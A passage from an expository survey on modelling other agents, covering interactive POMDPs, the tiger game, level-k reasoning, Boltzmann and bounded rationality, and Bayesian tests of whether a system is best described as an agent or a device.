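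4. It considers what j may have observed, and updates the model of j to match.

Only steps 1 and 4 depend on the kind of model. If the model is intentional, i solves j's planning problem in step 1 and updates j's belief by Bayes' rule in step 4. If it is sub-intentional, i looks up j's action probabilities in step 1, and in step 4 either adds the new observation to j's history or moves the controller to its next node.

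Suppose i doesn't know where the tiger is and knows that j doesn't know either. A rational j will listen, then put the probability that the tiger is on the left at either 0.85 or 0.15, depending on what it hears. If i also listens and hears a growl from the left and no creak, it puts the probability that the tiger is on the left at 0.85. It also puts the probability that j now thinks the tiger is more likely to be on the left at about 0.75, because j probably heard the same growl but may have misheard it.

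Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assumed that agent i can neither read agent j's model nor change it directly. Agent i can influence what j believes only by doing something that j can observe.

### How one move can rule out a model

Suppose i can see j's actions directly and considers two models of j, each with a probability of 1/2. In the intentional model, j is rational but deaf. Because j never learns where the tiger is, opening a door is always worth −45 to it, so it listens every time. The no-information model assigns a probability of 1/3 each to listening, opening the left door and opening the right door.

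If j listens three times, the probability of that sequence is 1 under the intentional model and 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27 under the no-information model. Bayes' rule raises the probability of the intentional model from 1/2 to 1 / (1 + 1/27) = 27/28. On the next turn, j opens a door.

| What i has seen j do | Intentional model | No-information model | Predicted chance that j listens next |
|---|---|---|---|
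| Nothing yet | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| Listen once | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.83 |
| Listen twice | 9/10 | 1/10 | 0.93 |
| Listen three times | 27/28 | 1/28 | 0.98 |
| Listen three times, then open a door | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

Opening a door is not optimal for a deaf agent, so the intentional model gave it a probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the model's probability of 27/28 by that zero, and no later evidence can raise it again, even if j listens on each of the next thousand turns. If j's hand slipped, i has discarded a nearly perfect model and now relies on one that predicts j will open a door two times out of three.

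The result is less drastic when i can only hear what j does. Suppose i hears a creak from the left instead of seeing the fourth action. The chance of such a creak is 5% if j listened and one in three under the no-information model, so the probability of the intentional model falls from 27/28 to about 0.80. It doesn't fall to zero because i may have misheard, although under that model j still cannot make a mistake. Boltzmann rationality removes the zero probabilities by making mistakes unlikely rather than impossible.

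Results showing that such beliefs come to predict another agent correctly generally require i's models to give some probability to whatever j actually does. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi left the questions of how to meet this condition and how to choose the starting probabilities for future research.

### Beliefs about beliefs

An intentional model of agent j contains j's beliefs, which may include a model of agent i and of i's beliefs about j. *How to Do Things with Words* (Gmytrasiewicz, 2020) illustrates this nesting with a well-known puzzle. Cheryl gives Albert and Bernard ten possible dates for her birthday: 15, 16 or 19 May, 17 or 18 June, 14 or 16 July, and 14, 15 or 17 August. She then tells Albert only the month and Bernard only the day. Albert says that he doesn't know the date, but he knows that Bernard doesn't either. Bernard says that he didn't know at first but does now. Albert then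 says that he knows too.

To solve the puzzle, we must work out what Albert thinks Bernard knows. Bernard would have known the date immediately if the day were the 18th or the 19th, because each appears only once. Albert is sure this didn't happen, so the month can't be May or June. Bernard can now tell the date, so the day isn't the 14th, which appears in both July and August. This leaves 16 July, 15 August and 17 August. Since Albert knows only the month, he can be certain of the date only if the month is July, so the birthday is 16 July.

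The puzzle needs only a few layers of this reasoning, but in general there is no last layer, so a program could keep improving its approximation of i's beliefs and never finish. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore built the models from the bottom up. A level-0 belief is about the physical world only, and a level-0 intentional model is an ordinary POMDP that treats other agents as part of the environment. A level-1 belief is about the physical world and level-0 models of the other agent, a level-2 belief also covers level-1 models, and so on. Sub-intentional models are available at every level. They contain no beliefs, and level-0 beliefs contain no models of other agents, so the recursion always stops at a sub-intentional model or a level-0 belief.

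The computation needed grows quickly with the number of levels. If i considers at most M models at each level and reasons at level l, it has to solve about M to the power l POMDPs. With ten models, that means 10 POMDPs at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. Even a single POMDP is hard to solve. For a fixed number of turns, the known exact methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and for an unlimited number, no algorithm can solve every case. With a sub-intentional model, i can get a prediction without solving anything.

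Planners reduce the computation in several ways. They can group models that predict the same behaviour. A player of the tiger game with one turn left will listen if it puts the probability that the tiger is on the left anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, so i doesn't need to know the exact value. Monte Carlo methods replace the full set of possibilities with a random sample. Applications often start from a short list of models. For example, *Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent* (2020) models a computer intruder as a rational agent and keeps a finite set of models of its beliefs and capabilities.

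*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) simplifies prediction by assuming that the other agent can see the state of the world directly. The assumption works best when the agents' sensors and movements are accurate. It would fail in the tiger game, where an agent that could see the tiger would never need to listen.

However much computing power it has, an agent that reasons at level 2 has no models of agents at level 2 or above. Gmytrasiewicz stated the general rule that no agent can model others as more sophisticated than itself. If i tried to model j completely, including j's complete model of i, it would run into the same kind of self-reference as McCarthy's robots when they predict their own actions. A more sophisticated opponent can exploit this limit by acting like one of the simpler agents that i does consider. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) adds an alarm that checks whether the opponent's behaviour is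 plausible under at least one of i's models, and switches i to a different policy if it isn't.

### What is lost by treating the other agent as noise

A planner can avoid this work by leaving j out of its beliefs and adding j's effects to the transition function as random noise. In the tiger game, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi gave each door a 0.1 probability of opening by itself on any turn, leaving a 0.8 probability that neither door opens.

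These figures come from an intentional model. On its last turn, a rational j opens the right-hand door if it gives the left side a probability above 0.9, opens the left-hand door if that probability is below 0.1, and otherwise listens. If i considers every possible belief of j's equally likely, it expects j to listen 80% of the time and to open the left-hand and right-hand doors 10% of the time each. With one turn left, the two methods therefore make the same prediction and have the same expected value.

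With two turns left, the interactive planner does better because it accounts for how j's behaviour changes when j has another turn to come. With three turns left, it also benefits from tracking j's beliefs. In one case, i started with no information about j's beliefs, then listened and heard a growl from the left and no creak. It predicted that on the next turn j would open the left-hand door with probability 0.009, listen with probability 0.966 and open the right-hand door with probability 0.025. The noise model still gave these actions probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

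A rough calculation shows why this matters to i. An agent playing alone that has heard two growls from the left can expect about 6.7 from opening the right-hand door. If i uses the noise model, it assigns a 20% chance to the tiger having moved between the growls, which lowers the expected value to about 4.8. If i uses the interactive model, that chance is about 3.4% and the expected value is about 6.4, even before i accounts for any creaks.

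The interactive planner also makes better use of creaks. When i hears a door open, it concludes that the tiger has probably moved and that j won't open another door for the next two turns because it has lost its own information. If i then hears two growls from the same side, it opens the other door, even if the growls contradict what it believed before the creak.

All these values assume that j is a rational agent and that i knows everything about it except what it believes. They show that i does better by modelling a rational agent as rational, but not how much i would lose if j were careless or had different goals from those i assumes. Treating the other agent as noise is sometimes the better choice. Panella and Gmytrasiewicz (2016), in *Bayesian Learning of Other Agents' Finite Controllers for Interactive POMDPs*, recommended it for an agent that doesn't know how the world responds to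 the two agents' actions. Such an agent has to learn how its environment behaves anyway, and can learn the other agent's effects as part of that.

### Learning a mechanism instead

Intentional models are only as good as the frames i considers. In practice, programmers usually give i the other agent's reward function or a short list of candidates. Panella and Gmytrasiewicz (2017), in *Interactive POMDPs with finite-state models of other agents*, wanted a method for cases where i has no idea what the other agent wants. They chose finite-state controllers because these don't require i to know this or to solve the other agent's planning problem, and don't assume that the other agent is rational.

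Agent i started with a probability distribution over controllers of every size, rather than a list of possible controllers. The distribution allowed for more nodes as j's observed behaviour became more complicated. A program then made random changes to a candidate controller, such as redirecting an arrow, splitting a node or merging two, and favoured the versions that better explained what i had seen. This produced a set of plausible controllers, each of which i treated as a possible model of j.

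In one test, j tried to reach a corner of a small maze and i tried to catch it. A 42-node controller produced j's behaviour. When i could observe j perfectly, i learned smaller controllers that behaved almost identically, because j spent less than 1% of its time in more than half of the nodes. When i's observations were imperfect, 256 of them were enough to raise its reward about 90% of the way from what it earned by assuming that j moved at random to what it earned when it was given j's true controller.

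Agent i also did better after learning a controller for a j that planned its moves as it went along, in a version of the tiger game where both players earn more if they find the prize together. A mechanistic model can therefore be useful even when the other agent is a planner. But the tests where i learned first and planned afterwards included comparisons with random choice, simple frequencies and the true controller, not with a well-chosen intentional model. The results show that controllers can capture useful habits, but not that they predict a rational agent better than a model of its goals would.

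Panella and Gmytrasiewicz didn't think either kind of model was always better, and suggested that combining them might sometimes work best. If i knows what j wants, modelling j as a controller leaves that information unused. A controller may also be useless in a new setting, whereas i can carry over what it has learned about j's preferences.

### Later work

Researchers have continued to use both kinds of model. In *Learning Others' Intentional Models in Multi-Agent Settings Using Interactive POMDPs*, Han and Gmytrasiewicz (2018) returned to intentional models, but had the agent learn them from observations by Bayesian inference and random sampling.

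Gmytrasiewicz used only intentional models when he added communication to the framework. In his example, a friend called Joe tells you before you leave your hotel that it is 45 degrees Fahrenheit outside. How far you should believe him depends on whether his weather app is set to the right city and whether he is playing a joke on you. If he is putting on shorts as he says it, you have reason to doubt him. You can't easily judge his honesty or his accuracy without a model of what he believes and wants. The same model lets you consider whether he expects you to retaliate later.

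*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) describes a newer mechanistic method, in which a language model writes short programs that could explain an agent's behaviour, such as patrolling a border until another agent appears and then chasing it. Bayesian inference then estimates which programs are most likely. The programs serve much the same purpose as Panella and Gmytrasiewicz's controllers but are easier for people to read.

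*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews another popular approach, in which a neural network learns to compress an opponent's policy into a short list of numbers that the agent uses to choose its own actions. These numbers need not separate what the opponent believes from what it wants, so nobody has to decide in advance whether to model the opponent as a rational utility maximiser or as a mechanism.

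The interactive POMDP is one of several frameworks for multi-agent planning, and some of the others are simpler. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) points out that somebody has to choose among them, and that one situation may need more than one, as when two agents compete while three others work as a team. The paper proposes a specialised language for writing a suitable model for each situation.

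A language model can also play against an opponent without a separate planner. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested language models in a game between a seeker and a hider, against increasingly sophisticated opponents, the last of which modelled how the other player learns. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider against that opponent, while the 72-billion-parameter version scored −13.0 and −16.1. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024 and is far behind the best current models, but the study also found no consistent gain from asking models to reason for longer.

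## What lies between a perfect maximiser and a bare mechanism?

A perfect maximiser never makes a mistake, so a single mistake can rule it out as a model of someone, as it did with the deaf player in the tiger game. No evidence can rule out the no-information model, but that model leaves out what the player wants. Economists, psychologists and AI researchers have developed many models between these extremes. Each drops a particular part of perfect rationality, such as always picking the best action or predicting other people correctly, and keeps the rest.

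### Boltzmann rationality

A Boltzmann-rational agent might take any action, but better actions are exponentially more likely. If V(a) is the value of action a, the agent takes it with probability

P(a) = exp(βV(a)) / Σ exp(βV(a′))

The sum is over all available actions, and β sets how strongly the choice depends on value. Suppose there are two actions, worth 1 and 0.

| β | Chance of the better action | Chance of the worse action |
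|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

As β grows, the agent approaches a perfect maximiser. At β = 0 it chooses at random, as in the no-information model. In between, the more value a mistake loses, the less often the agent makes it. β can be interpreted only relative to the units of V, because multiplying every value by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten.

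The deaf player values listening at −1 and opening either door at −45. With β = 0.1, it opens each door about 1.2% of the time. If it listens three times and then opens a door, the probability of the intentional model falls from 0.96 to about 0.47 instead of to zero. Three more turns of listening bring the probability back to 0.96.

Researchers have derived the formula in more than one way. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) starts from satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough. If we know only how far a person's average reward falls short of the best possible, many sets of choice probabilities would fit. The Boltzmann formula gives the most random of them, so it adds no further assumptions about how the person chooses. In the example with two actions, an average shortfall of 0.27 gives β = 1, and a larger shortfall gives a smaller β. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse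 Reinforcement Learning* (2018) summarises a different derivation, published by Ortega and Braun in 2013. Their agent starts out indifferent between its actions and has limited energy for finding out which are good, and the best it can do is choose according to the Boltzmann formula.

Neither derivation shows that people's mistakes are in fact random. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, gave the example of a woman who can walk to work by route A, B or C. B is the shortest, but she takes A four days in a row. If we are sure that she only wants a short walk, the Boltzmann model gives B the same high probability on the fifth day as on the first, because it makes each day's mistake independent of the last. Real people have habits. (An observer who wasn't sure what she wanted might decide that she likes route A, which is a different error.)

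Laidlaw and Dragan's solution was to apply the formula to whole policies instead of separate choices:

P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

Here J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. For example, suppose the woman has one of two habits, taking A nine days in ten or taking B nine days in ten, with probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. The chance that she takes A on the first day is about 0.32. After she takes A four days in a row, Bayes' rule puts the probability of the A habit above 0.999, and the chance that she takes A on the fifth day is 0.90.

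They tested this on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, ordinary Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' moves no better than random guessing. The version with policies did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other people's games, although it learned only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes. It had the advantage that the players' goal was known. It still assumes that people are usually close to optimal, so it may do badly with someone who isn't.

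Both versions are intentional models, since they rank actions or habits by how well they serve the person's goal. Neither explains why she is attached to route A. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) lets β vary with the situation, so a person can be careful in one place and careless in another, but it doesn't explain the carelessness either.

### Level-k reasoning

Boltzmann rationality allows for an agent sometimes choosing options it values less. *Level-k reasoning* still assumes that agents act on their values, but simplifies their beliefs about other players. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically. A level-1 player best responds to the belief that everyone else is at level 0, a level-2 player to the belief that everyone else is at level 1, and so on.

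The standard test is a number-guessing game, or beauty contest. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the mean wins. If level-0 players choose at random, their guesses average 50, so a level-1 player guesses about 33.3, a level-2 player 22.2 and a level-3 player 14.8. A level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, which approaches 0 as k rises. In equilibrium, where everyone best responds to what the others actually do, all the players choose 0, because if they all chose a higher number, each would do better by guessing lower than the rest.

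In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran four sessions of this game with 67 people and a prize of 20 Deutschmarks per round, then about $13. In the first round their guesses averaged 36.73, and nobody chose 0. One in ten chose a number above 67, even though two-thirds of the mean can never be that high. Nearly half of the guesses were close to the predictions for level 1 or level 2, and at most a tenth reflected three or more steps of reasoning. The best guess would have been about 25, so a level-2 player would have come much closer to winning than someone who played the equilibrium. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) found that most of the language models they tested chose lower numbers than people do.

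Nagel had the same groups play four rounds and announced the results after each. In one session, the mean fell from 39.7 to 28.6, then 20.2 and 16.7. The fall doesn't seem to reflect deeper reasoning, because two steps remained the most common depth throughout when measured from the previous round's mean instead of 50. Nagel thought a simpler rule explained the changes better. Players who had aimed too high relative to the previous mean aimed lower next time, and those who had aimed too low aimed higher. This rule fitted about 73% of the changes. It predicts players' next moves from the last result, without attributing to them any beliefs about the other players, so it is close to a sub-intentional model. We may therefore need different kinds of model for the same people in the first round and in later ones.

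In a related model, the *cognitive hierarchy*, a player can believe that the others are spread over all the lower levels, not just the one immediately below. For example, a level-2 player who thinks half of the others are at level 0 and half at level 1 expects a mean of 41.7 and guesses 27.8.

These models depend on what level-0 players do. To find out, Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, put 72 people in teams of two and had each suggest a number to their partner, with a message arguing for it. The suggestions averaged 36.56, almost exactly Nagel's figure. Eleven people were clearly level 0, judging by their messages, and their suggestions averaged 49.82. Players who reasoned about unstrategic opponents expected them to average about 57.6. The usual assumption that level-0 players average 50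 is therefore about right for this game.

The level-k model failed badly in another game. In the *11–20 game*, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 points and receive that amount, plus a bonus of 20 if they ask for exactly one less than the other player. An unstrategic player would presumably ask for 20, so level 1 asks for 19, level 2 for 18 and so on. Wang and colleagues used a version in which the numbers sit in a row of boxes, running from left to right from 19 down to 11, then 20. The bonus goes to the player who picks the box immediately to the left of the other player's. Level 1 should pick 11, the box next to 20, and only level 9 should pick 19. Yet people mostly chose 19 and 20, as they had in an earlier experiment. It is hard to believe that those who chose 19 were reasoning nine steps ahead. Only 12 of the 31 people whose messages put them at level 0 in this game suggested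 20, and other players' expectations of level-0 players didn't match what those players did.

Choices alone often can't reveal a player's level of reasoning. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players keep choosing whether to cooperate or take advantage of each other (defect). Someone who always defects may believe that opponents choose their strategies at random, which is a level-1 belief, or that they always defect too, which is a level-2 belief. Gill and Rosokha therefore used data on both the strategies people chose and those they expected from others. They classified a substantial fraction of their 394 students as level 1 or level 2. Students who scored higher on a reasoning test were more likely to be at level 2, and level 2 became more common with experience.

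Level-k models are intentional from level 1 up, because the player has a goal and beliefs and does what is best given both. Level 0 is a mechanism, or close to one, so a level-1 player is a rational agent who treats everyone else as a mechanism.

### Agents with a particular flaw

Another approach keeps the whole apparatus of rational planning and changes one part of it. A planner values an action by the equation

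Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The value of action a in state s is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the states s′ it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities P. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of future rewards. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) models two common human flaws by changing these terms. It represents a false belief about how the world works by replacing P with the person's mistaken version, and short-sightedness by lowering γ.

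Someone who moves a robotic arm the wrong way because the controls are unfamiliar has a false belief of this kind. A player in the tiger game also has one if he thinks his hearing is right 95% of the time when it is right 85% of the time. On his last turn, after a single growl from the left, he expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 from opening the right-hand door, so he opens it. The true expected value is −6.5, and he would have done better to listen again. His choice is rational given what he believes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how cognitive scientists model people in the same way, as POMDP planners whose beliefs may be false.

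Lowering γ makes a person impatient but doesn't make him change his mind as time passes. *Hyperbolic discounting* does both by dividing an outcome's value by 1 + kD, where D is the delay and k measures impatience. Smith, for example, buys a chocolate bar at the checkout although he knows it will give him hives. If the chocolate is worth 10 to him, the hives are worth −15 and start a day later, and k is 1 per day, then at the checkout the bar is worth 10 − 15/2 = 2.5, so he buys it. Thirty days earlier, it was worth 10/31 − 15/32, or about −0.15, so he would have resolved not to buy it. No fixed γ can produce this reversal, because it shrinks both outcomes by the same proportion for each extra day of waiting.

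*Prospect theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, changes how people evaluate risks. It replaces expected utility with

Σ w(p) v(x)

Here x is a gain or loss relative to some reference point, usually what the person has now. The function v gives losses more weight than gains of the same size, and w exaggerates small probabilities and understates large ones. Suppose a woman counts every pound lost as two, and treats a 1% chance as 5%, a 99% chance as 90% and a 50% chance as 50%. She turns down a coin toss that would win her £15 or lose her £10, because to her it is worth 7.5 − 10 = −2.5, although on average she would gain £2.50. But she pays £2 for a 1% chance of £100, because to her the ticket is worth 0.05 × 98 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.3, although on average she would lose £1.

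She isn't an expected-utility maximiser, but the model is still intentional because we predict what she does from what she wants and what she thinks the odds are. Stich had asked for such models when he proposed describing agents with specified weaknesses and testing which description fits. But we have to specify the weakness before we make the prediction. If we can add a new flaw each time someone surprises us, we can fit any behaviour, just as Shah could write a utility function for a twitching robot.

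### Agents with limited time to think

None of the models so far accounts for how hard it is to find the best action. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates the problem with two mazes, each containing an orange star and a blue star. An agent goes to the orange star in the first maze, where both are easy to find, but goes to the blue one in the second, where the walls make the route to the orange star harder to work out. The route is no longer than in the first maze, so the values of the actions are the same. The Boltzmann formula depends only on those values, so it must give the same probabilities in both mazes.

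*Resource-rational analysis* counts the effort of thinking as part of the agent's decision. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) summarises the idea as "optimality under constraints". An agent should keep thinking as long as it expects the improvement in its decision to outweigh the effort. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) uses this rule to explain why people give up early on some problems. Suppose another minute's thought would improve a chess player's move by 4 points, the next minute by 2 and the one after that by half a point. If the effort of each minute is equivalent to losing 1 point, she should think for two minutes and then move. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes that limited resources are one reason people and animals use rules of thumb.

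Working out whether more thought is worthwhile also takes thought, and an observer who is free to choose how heavily to penalise thinking can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Many researchers therefore specify a way of planning and a limit on it, rather than assuming that people ration their thinking perfectly.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built such a planner:

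1. The agent draws a random search budget, which is the number of future states it will consider. Medium budgets are the most likely.
2. It searches for a plan, usually exploring the most promising states but sometimes others.
3. When the budget runs out, it adopts a partial plan that leads to a promising state and carries it out.
4. It plans again when it reaches the end of that plan or when something unexpected happens.

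This agent can fail in ways that people recognise. In one test, it had to collect a gem from a maze of locked doors, with keys that each work only once. It used its first key on a door that brought it closer to the gem, without accounting for the two other keys it needed, and got stuck. An observer who assumes this kind of planning can still work out which gem it was trying to reach. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge the agent's goal as they watched ten such journeys, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful. The people's judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with those of a program that assumed limited planning, and 0.51 with those of a program that assumed Boltzmann rationality. With so few people, this is only a pilot study, but there is a clear reason for the difference. When the agent turned back to fetch a key it had missed, the people took this as a sign of its goal,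 while the Boltzmann program could treat it as a random mistake.

Jacob and colleagues estimated each agent's computational budget from its behaviour. In simulated mazes, their method predicted 44% of moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model, but they had generated the data from their own model. In real chess games, it predicted 44.2% of moves, barely more than the best alternative's 43.8%. The estimated budgets still made sense, since they were larger for stronger players and for games with more time per move.

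Later work has relaxed other assumptions. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) lets a robot infer goals as short programs, so nobody has to list the possible goals in advance. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) builds on evidence that people plan with a simplified picture of the world that leaves out things they aren't paying attention to. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) infers the limits on a person's planning instead of their goals.

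Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, let the planning depth change from moment to moment. They used data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Their model predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8% of the drivers', compared with 61.0% and 65.4% for the best fixed depth and 54.9% and 62.9% for unlimited planning. Limited planning is therefore a more accurate account of people than unlimited planning, but it isn't necessarily the best predictor of their next move on a familiar task. A network that imitated people, with no goals or planning, predicted 68.9% of the pedestrians' actions and 79.4% of the drivers'.

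### Kind or degree?

We can model a person as more or less rational, to any degree we like, by adjusting the search budget, the level k or β. Whether the model uses the person's goals at all looks more like a difference of kind. We can test for it by changing only the goal and checking whether the prediction changes.

When the mouse smells no cat, running is worth about 7 to it if there is cheese beyond the hole and about −1.7 if there is only a crumb, and staying put is worth 0. With β = 0.5, the mouse runs 97% of the time for cheese and 30% of the time for a crumb. With β = 0.01, the figures are 52% and 50%. With β = 0, both are exactly 50%, so the goal no longer affects the prediction. Only the model with β = 0 is sub-intentional, but its predictions are almost the same as those with β = 0.01.

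A single model can also treat a player partly as a mechanism and partly as a maximiser. Jacob and colleagues' chess model starts from a network that has learned to copy human moves, then searches ahead for moves that are more likely to win. The network alone predicted 42.1% of moves, so the search added only about two percentage points. The model as a whole doesn't need to be classed as one kind or the other. Each part either uses the player's goal or doesn't, but the prediction can depend more or less on the parts that do.

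## How can an observer work out which description fits?

An observer can compare descriptions of a system by how probable each one makes its recorded behaviour. In the tiger game, this meant comparing two fully specified models, a deaf player and a random one. Usually the observer doesn't know which goal or mechanism to consider, so it has to weigh many possible goals against many possible mechanisms. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) showed how to do this from behaviour alone. Other researchers have proposed examining a system's internal states, changing the effects of its actions, or measuring how much its best-fitting goal improves predictions.

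### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues call a system a *device* when the observer describes it by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an *agent* when the observer describes it by a goal it pursues. Both descriptions are available for any system, so the observer asks which predicts it better. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each possible device d, work out how likely it was to produce the recorded outputs from the recorded inputs.
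2. Average these probabilities, giving each device a prior weight w(d): M_device = Σ w(d) P(outputs | inputs, d).
3. Do the same for agents, with one agent for each possible goal u: M_agent = Σ w(u) P(outputs | inputs, u).
4. Give the two kinds of description equal prior probability and apply Bayes' rule: P(agent | record) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

At each move, an agent in step 3 takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε and one of the others with probability ε. The observer doesn't know ε, so it averages over every value from 0 to 1. Suppose there are always four possible actions and only one is best. Under that goal, a run of 20 correct moves has probability 1/21, and a run of 20 with one particular mistake has probability 1/1,260. The mistake counts against the goal but doesn't rule it out. Unlike a Boltzmann-rational agent, this one is as likely to make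 a disastrous mistake as a trivial one.

To test the method, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a small maze containing four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. An agent's goal was to reach one particular balloon. A device could respond only to its own last move and to what was in the cell ahead, which made 24 possible situations. The observer learned a device's habits by counting its moves in each situation, starting from an imaginary count of one for each direction, as in fictitious play.

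| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for a device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Took a slow route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Changed goals on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

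The figures for devices and agents are negative log likelihoods. Each is the natural logarithm of a probability with the minus sign removed, measured in nats, so a smaller number means a better prediction. To turn a difference into odds, we raise e to that power. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the difference was 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85 nats, which gives odds of about 940 to 1.

A device that runs in circles is easy to predict from its habits. Suppose it circles a block of four empty cells. It meets only four situations, one for each direction it has just moved in, and always turns the same way. If each situation comes up six times, predicting from habits gives a total log loss of 17.7 nats over 24 steps, close to the 18.01 in the table. A goal of reaching a balloon explains hardly any of those turns.

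The slow route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it was stronger evidence of an agent than the perfect route. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so even an inefficient route to it included many moves that an observer would expect from an agent with that goal but not from simple habits.

In another case, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall. We might be tempted to say that it wanted to avoid walls, but a rule for turning at walls predicted it much better than any of the four goals. (The published figures for this case don't agree with one another, though they all favour the device.)

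Both descriptions predicted the random walk worse than a uniform guess would. Giving each direction a probability of 1/4 at every step would need 100 × ln 4 = 138.6 nats, which is lower than either figure in the table. The odds of 12 to 1 therefore mean only that the device description predicted less badly than the agent description. Orseau and colleagues assumed that one of the two descriptions must be right, so an observer who uses their method also needs to check whether the favoured description predicts well.

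### What the answer depends on

The observer can recognise only the goals it has considered. A robot that circled the maze to guard it would have been classified as a device, because guarding was not one of the four goals. But adding goals gives each one a smaller share of the prior probability. If the observer had started with about 3,800 equally likely goals, and only one had fitted the straight run to the balloon, the odds of 940 to 1 would have fallen to about even.

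The observer must also decide whether goals can change. In the fourth case in the table, the triangle headed toward one balloon and then turned toward the green one. Orseau and colleagues allowed for this by giving the agent a probability of 1/(t + 1) of changing its goal at step t. Without that allowance, the agent's figure rose from 30.30 to 92.14 nats, well above the device's 64.49, so the same path became overwhelming evidence for a device instead of an agent.

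The choice of devices matters just as much. A device that sees only the cell ahead cannot store a route. At the other extreme, the observer could consider every computer program and use Solomonoff's prior, which gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ. Some of those programs plan toward goals. If a general-purpose planner takes k bits to write, any agent can be rewritten as a device only k bits longer. The odds in favour of an agent then never exceed about 2 to the power k, however long the observer watches.

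One response is to penalise programs that take a long time to run, which counts against describing a planner as a device. But the observer applies no such penalty to the computation needed to work out an agent's best actions, so almost anything might then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggested compensating by doubling the penalty for complicated goals, so that a goal of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2 to the power −2ℓ. They offered this as one possible adjustment, and the theory doesn't require that exact amount.

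Their example is AlphaGo, a Go-playing system whose neural network plays well even without searching ahead. Describing it as a device means listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. But to predict its next move from those few words, an observer has to know which moves are good. Someone who plays badly could predict that AlphaGo will win, but not where it will put the next stone.

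Finally, the conclusion depends on the choice of equal priors. An observer who initially thought that only one moving object in a thousand was an agent would consider the two descriptions about equally likely after seeing the straight run to the balloon.

### Reading internal states as beliefs

If we can see inside a system, we can ask whether its internal states behave like beliefs. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, consider a machine that receives inputs, changes its internal state and produces an output that depends on that state. To interpret it as an agent, the observer makes up a POMDP, which includes hidden states of an imagined world and rewards, and matches each internal state of the machine to a belief about that world. The interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions:

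- Whenever an input changes the machine's state, the new state matches the belief that Bayes' rule would produce from the old one.
- The machine's output is always the best action, given the current belief and the rewards.

Biehl and Virgo illustrated this with a machine whose state is a number m between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if m is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise, and a pair of formulas determines how m changes. This description involves no beliefs, but m can also be read as the probability that an imagined world is in state A rather than state B. At m = 0 the machine outputs 1, and if it then receives input 1, m becomes 0.25. In the imagined world, taking action 1 in state B leads to A or B with equal probability, and input 1 follows 20% of the time in A and 60% of the time in B. Bayes' rule also gives (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25. The other formulas match in the same way,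 and the outputs are the best actions for a known set of rewards.

A machine can have a consistent interpretation even if every belief it attributes to the machine is false, because the conditions concern how the beliefs and actions fit together. But the conditions also require exact Bayesian updating and perfect choice, so a person who forgets things or a robot that approximates would not meet them.

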